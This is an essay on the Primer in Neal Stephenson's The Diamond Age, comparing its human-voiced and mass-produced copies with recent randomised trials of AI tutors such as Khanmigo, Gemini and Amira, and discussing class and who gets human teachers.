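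In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced an AI version of Darth Vader with the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Gulf Today's *AI is advancing even faster than Stephenson imagined* (2025) compares this with Stephenson's ractors and reports that the character was popular with the game's fans. That doesn't prove that players would have mistaken the voice for a live actor's. Vader is also an easy case, because he talks through a breathing mask and doesn't have to comfort a four-year-old like Nell. But players were happy to talk to a synthetic voice in an interactive drama, and Hackworth thought he needed people to provide such voices.

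The Screen Actors Guild filed a labour complaint against the game's maker, Epic Games. Jones's estate had given permission, but the union objected that Epic could have hired actors for the part and had not notified the union or negotiated terms with it. A company might replace a real-world Miranda in the same way and keep using her voice.

If a synthetic voice replaced Miranda's, Nell might not hear any difference. She would get the same lessons in the same warm tone, and might well grow up just as sure that something in the book loved her. In the novel she is right, and there is a woman for her to find. With a synthetic voice she would be wrong, and a better voice would make that harder for her to discover. Nell would also lose the one person who worked out from the book's stories that a child was in trouble and went to look for her.

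## What happens when the Primer is copied

Most of the girls who grow up with a Primer have no one like Miranda, the actress who voices Nell's copy. Elizabeth and Fiona own authorised copies with human voices. About a quarter of a million abandoned Chinese girls, who call themselves the Mouse Army, use mass-produced copies with machine-generated voices.

| | Home and class | Voice | Time with the Primer | What became of her |
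|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nell | Neglected thete, later taken in by Constable Moore | Almost entirely Miranda | From age four until she is a young woman | Leads a new phyle |
| Elizabeth | Granddaughter of an Equity Lord | Hundreds of ractors | Loses interest years before the others leave school | Runs away to join a secretive phyle |
| Fiona | Engineer's daughter whose father is away for ten years | Mostly her father, it seems | Through much of her father's absence | Joins a theatre troupe in London |
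| Mouse Army | Abandoned as infants, with no families | Machine-generated | Throughout childhood | Follow Nell as their queen |

Finkle-McGraw uses his bills to work out who voiced the books, in a passage that Rogalski reproduces. Hundreds of ractors voiced Elizabeth's copy. Fiona's bills were strikingly low because someone, "probably her father", did much of the work for free. Her father, Hackworth, spent those ten years among the Drummers, with his personality largely submerged in their shared mind, and stayed in touch with her through the characters in her Primer. She joins him when he comes back, and later stays behind with the actors in London.

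Whether Elizabeth's education succeeds depends on who is judging it. She runs off to CryptNet, a phyle that operates in secret. Her grandfather, who had wanted her to become subversive, is pleased because he regards this as youthful rebellion. But little of this is due to the Primer, since she had stopped reading it years before. Miss Stricken, a teacher at the academy who hits her pupils for minor offences, probably did more to turn her against neo-Victorian life.

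### An experiment with too many differences

Finkle-McGraw's experiment has only one girl in each condition, and the girls differ in almost everything else as well as the voice, so the table can't establish that Miranda made the difference. Finkle-McGraw comes close to that conclusion when he tells Carl Hollywood that the ractor was central and that he had never planned for her to be.

Nell, Elizabeth and Fiona needed different things. In another scene that Rogalski quotes, Finkle-McGraw and Fiona's mother watch the three girls cross a garden towards a wall. Elizabeth runs ahead and touches it first, and Fiona follows. Nell hangs back, looks along the wall and finds a hidden passage. Finkle-McGraw says that Nell "knows what a wall is", and that she learned it early. The narrator attributes the difference to "emotional stance" and says that Miss Matheson's tests had ruled out native intelligence.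 This counts against the idea that Nell was simply cleverer, but the girls had used their Primers for years before the school tested them, so it would have been hard to separate innate ability from learning.

The girls also differ in temperament. Fiona's mother says her daughter would have flown down the passage hoping for unicorns, because she wants to live in a world "where magic is everywhere". A book that adapts to its reader could easily feed that wish. Rogalski concludes from Fiona's case that following a child's curiosity isn't enough.

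Fiona's case is also hard to explain if Nell succeeded because she was loved. Fiona's Primer also had one main voice, that of her father, Hackworth, who had committed a crime to get it for her. Perhaps Miranda was better at voicing a Primer, since Hackworth did it from inside a collective trance. Or perhaps a loving voice in a book can't make up for a father who has left home. The critic Sherryl Vint argues instead that Fiona had no community of readers to share her story with and so used the Primer only to escape. That is a little hard to reconcile with the fact that two of her friends at school had Primers of their own.

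Nell, meanwhile, had Harv, Constable Moore and Miss Matheson. The fact that all three girls attended the same academy does not clearly rule out schooling as an explanation, because Nell was there only because Finkle-McGraw had intervened in the experiment he was watching and asked Miss Matheson to take her.

A fairer test would give the same book to many girls from similar homes and randomly choose which of them had the same ractor throughout. The Mouse Army has enough girls for such a test, but they had no families, and Hackworth had altered their books.

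### The Mouse Army

Dr. X rescued the girls after poor Chinese families abandoned them, and needed a way to raise them. Judge Fang's court had caught Hackworth by then, and made him adapt the Primer for the girls as part of his punishment. The new program ran on a bulk compiler that made dozens of books at a time.

The pages cost almost nothing to copy, but the voices needed human performers. To give each girl her own ractor, as Nell had Miranda, Dr. X would have needed a quarter of a million ractors for years, and he had no patron like Finkle-McGraw to pay them. Hackworth therefore offered the court automatic voices that were "not as good, but serviceable". Fang thought the result sounded a bit dull, with the rhythm slightly wrong. The human voice is the handmade part of the Primer, and handmade things are a mark of class in New Atlantis.

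Hackworth made another change in the same conversation. He devised a trick "almost without thinking about it", the narrator says, and slipped it in while offering to make the content "more suitable for the unique cultural requirements of the Han readership". The novel doesn't explain the trick at that point. It most likely tied the girls' books to Nell's, because the girls grow up inside a story in which she is the princess, and they learn to revere her.

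The girls meet Nell in person when the Fists, a rebel movement, are driving foreigners out of Shanghai. By then they are well-trained fighters and capable engineers. They rescue Nell, accept her as their queen and help her protect other people trying to get out, at one point linking arms to form a raft. At the end of the novel, Nell leads a new phyle made up largely of these girls, with Carl Hollywood as an adviser.

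On a generous reading, Dr. X probably saved the girls' lives, and the Primers gave them an education they would otherwise have mostly or entirely lacked. They learned enough to save themselves and many strangers, and they gained a community that wants them. Their education also applied Judge Fang's maxim that teaching should make no distinction of classes on an unprecedented scale.

But the girls didn't choose their leader in any ordinary sense. Finkle-McGraw wanted a book that would teach a girl to live with ambiguity and judge for herself, but the mass-produced version taught girls to follow someone. The critic Alper calls the result "pseudo-emancipation" and notes that the orphans go without exactly the parts of the Primer that involve a family. If Hackworth's trick put Nell at the centre of every story, a warm human voice reading the same stories would probably have made the girls more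 devoted to her, so it would be a mistake to blame the machine voices for their obedience.

So Hackworth largely controlled these childhoods. Dr. X ordered the books and Fang's court approved them, but neither seems to have known about the trick, and Hackworth gave it hardly any thought. Nell's Primer also had a hidden agenda, but she had Harv and Constable Moore to tell her where the book fell short. The orphans had no one like that, and because their books all carried the same change, comparing them would not have exposed it. The outcome can't have suited Dr. X either. He wanted to free China from dependence on neo-Victorian technology, but a neo-Victorian engineer's program led the girls Dr. X had saved to serve a foreign queen.

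Dr. X eventually decides that saving the girls was virtuous but that he was mistaken to think they could be brought up properly. He had raised them with books because he lacked the means to raise them one by one, and he now believes that "the only proper way to raise a child is within a family". His regret is a little convenient, since these girls' families had already given them up. The practical alternative to the books was an orphanage with too few adults, which may well have been worse.

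### A crowd without names

Several critics object to how Stephenson writes these girls. The Nerds of Color describes them as "faceless and voiceless", always in a group and at times alarmingly self-denying. The scholar Greta Aiyu Niu compares them to the Asian factory workers whose labour supports a white engineer, and finds Nell's rise "eerily reminiscent" of British imperial rule. Roh, Huang and Niu make a similar criticism of Dr. X in *Technologizing Orientalism*, listing him with *Star Trek*'s Khan among modern versions of an old figure, the Asian villain who combines ancient cunning with advanced science.

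The book's contrast between bespoke and bulk-made Primers supports the view that the sameness is deliberate, and that Stephenson is showing what mass education does to children who get no individual attention. But he could have shown this without treating the girls as interchangeable himself. Nell argues with Constable Moore about what neo-Victorians believe and why. A similar argument between two of the orphans about Princess Nell would have shown whether any of them had doubts, and it would have made the new phyle look more like something they had joined. The only Primer readers whose inner lives the novel explores at any length live among the neo-Victorians, and the Chinese girls are mostly there to help one of them.

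### Stephenson's grade

In his June 2025 talk to AI researchers, Stephenson was content that the Primer doesn't always work. Two of the three copies end in "a sort of fizzle", he said, because the girls lose interest, and he thought this outcome measured and realistic. He was more critical of the third, admitting that he had been influenced by a techno-utopian mood common in the mid-1990s, when he and many others assumed that giving everyone access to the world's knowledge would release "vast stores of pent-up human potential". He thinks this happened to some degree, but that many people prefer to watch TikTok for hours, and that some who do their own research online come to believe, wrongly, that vaccines contain microchips.

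His summary doesn't fully match the novel. The text says that Elizabeth lost interest in her Primer, but it doesn't say this of Fiona, who seems to have stayed attached to hers. He also counts only three copies, which leaves out the Mouse Army, the only case in the book where a mass of poor children get Primers. Those girls use their Primers faithfully and become formidable. This is the 1990s belief in its purest form, except that the girls must also be obedient.

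Stephenson said that the same cycle of enthusiasm and disillusionment was now repeating with AI, but faster. Researchers can test AI teaching software more fairly than Finkle-McGraw could test the Primer, because they can choose at random which pupils get it.

### What pupils did with an AI tutor

Khan Academy, a non-profit with free online lessons and exercises, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. It is supposed to coach pupils with hints and questions rather than give them the answer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available beside each exercise. The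 other grades carried on as usual, with a mixture of teaching and other practice software.

The chosen grades did slightly better, by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread) over a school year. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the implied gain was 0.14, enough to move a mid-ranking pupil past about 6% of the others. Good human tutoring gains about 0.3, but it often costs several thousand dollars per pupil each year, while this programme cost about $15.

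Khanmigo may have contributed little to the gain, because pupils learned about as much per hour of practice as in earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. In the second year, 96 per cent of the pupils whose records the researchers could match sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on ready-made prompts or replies such as "idk", and some pupils asked for jokes or raps.

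Khan Academy reads the trial more favourably. It points out that the comparison classes also used educational software, so the 0.14 is a gain over the alternatives, among pupils who started the year behind. That is fair, but it applies to the whole package, and the trial can't show how much the AI added.

The company's founder, Sal Khan, has been franker about its AI tutor. In WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he calls it "a non-event" for many students and compares it to a teacher who sits at the back of the room waiting for pupils to ask for help. The Primer starts the conversation itself, but that may not be enough to get pupils to use a tutor. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote in it.

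*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in the same district that isolated the effect of an AI tutor. More than 6,000 pupils used the same practice program, with or without the tutor, and some had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Pupils with the AI worked more slowly, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, among pupils who had to get three in a row, those with the AI scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of problem they had practised. The difference was only marginally significant, but it fits the scene in which Nell learns to light a fire, where she can't go on until she has done it and the hints come after she fails.

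Larger gains are possible. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a Google report, describes a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. According to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), pupils who used Google's Gemini in a guided-learning mode gained 0.258 standard deviations in mathematics over the control group in eight weeks. That is a large effect for so little time, though eight weeks is too short to tell whether it lasts. The strongest pupils gained the most.

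Tutors in a British trial had a job close to Miranda's. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025) had an AI model draft messages to 165 pupils in five secondary schools, and expert tutors checked every message before it went out. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with almost no changes, and the pupils did at least as well as those whose tutors wrote their own messages. Oreopoulos and Low add that the platform presented the tutor to pupils as human. As in Nell's Primer, a machine wrote most of the lines and they passed through a person before reaching the child, though these tutors, unlike Miranda, could rewrite a line they disliked.

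Adding human support has had mixed results. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) report two trials of an AI program for teaching reading, with about 350 primary-school children. Some children used it alone, while others worked in small groups with a human tutor who chatted with and encouraged them but didn't teach reading. Nearly half the children working alone never opened the program, and their average use was two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Tutors increased average use by about one minute and four minutes respectively, and the children they supported read 71 to 80 per cent more stories, but their reading scores didn't improve. This is weak evidence against human support, because even the supported children used the program for far less than the 30 minutes a week that its provider recommends. The trials also didn't test support like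 Miranda's, since some of the tutors were middle-school pupils.

The trials as a whole go against the simple form of the 1990s belief. Access alone did rather little, and the children who most needed help were often the least likely to use it. Robinson and colleagues found that the children who used the program on their own tended to be the higher achievers. Stephenson was right that the book would fail with some children, but he may have been wrong about which ones. In the novel, the girl with the least can't put the book down, while the girl with every advantage gets bored.

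### Who gets people and who gets software

In the novel, rich children get human voices and poor children get machine ones, except for Nell, because a lord pays her bills. Schools today don't divide children quite so neatly. Alpha School, a for-profit American chain, charges tens of thousands of dollars a year at most of its campuses and teaches academic subjects largely by software. Jacobson (2026) reports in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that its pupils spend two hours a day learning from AI and the rest on "life skills" such as running a food truck or producing a musical. Rich parents are willing to buy machine teaching, but their fees also pay for the rest of the day, when the children do things with adults and with each other.

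New Mexico pays about $2.7 million a year for Amira, a reading program with a purple-haired avatar that listens to children read aloud. The state has required schools to use it three times a year to assess pupils from kindergarten to second grade. Some schools have also used it for tutoring, which the state does not require. Wendy Graham, a teacher and mother in Las Cruces, told Jacobson that when her daughter stumbled over the word "usually", Amira had her repeat it and spend time defining it, although the girl knew what it meant and had trouble sounding it out. Graham said children do their best for people, not for robots.

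Amira's makers say it lets teachers hear every child read and spot early those who are struggling, which is hard for a teacher with a full class. That would be a good use of a machine voice if a person then had time to help those children. The pupils in Tennessee had something like this, because they used Khanmigo in small groups with a teacher present. It would be worse for the software to replace the adult, but a district short of money will be tempted to allow that for the same reason Dr. X was.

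Parents in New Mexico also worried about how long the company kept recordings of their children's voices. After they objected, the state let districts choose another assessment. Las Cruces turned off the recording, offered a paper test and said it would stop using Amira as a tutor. A fee-paying family at Alpha School can switch schools if it dislikes the software, but these families had to persuade a state, and the girls of the Mouse Army had no parents to object for them.
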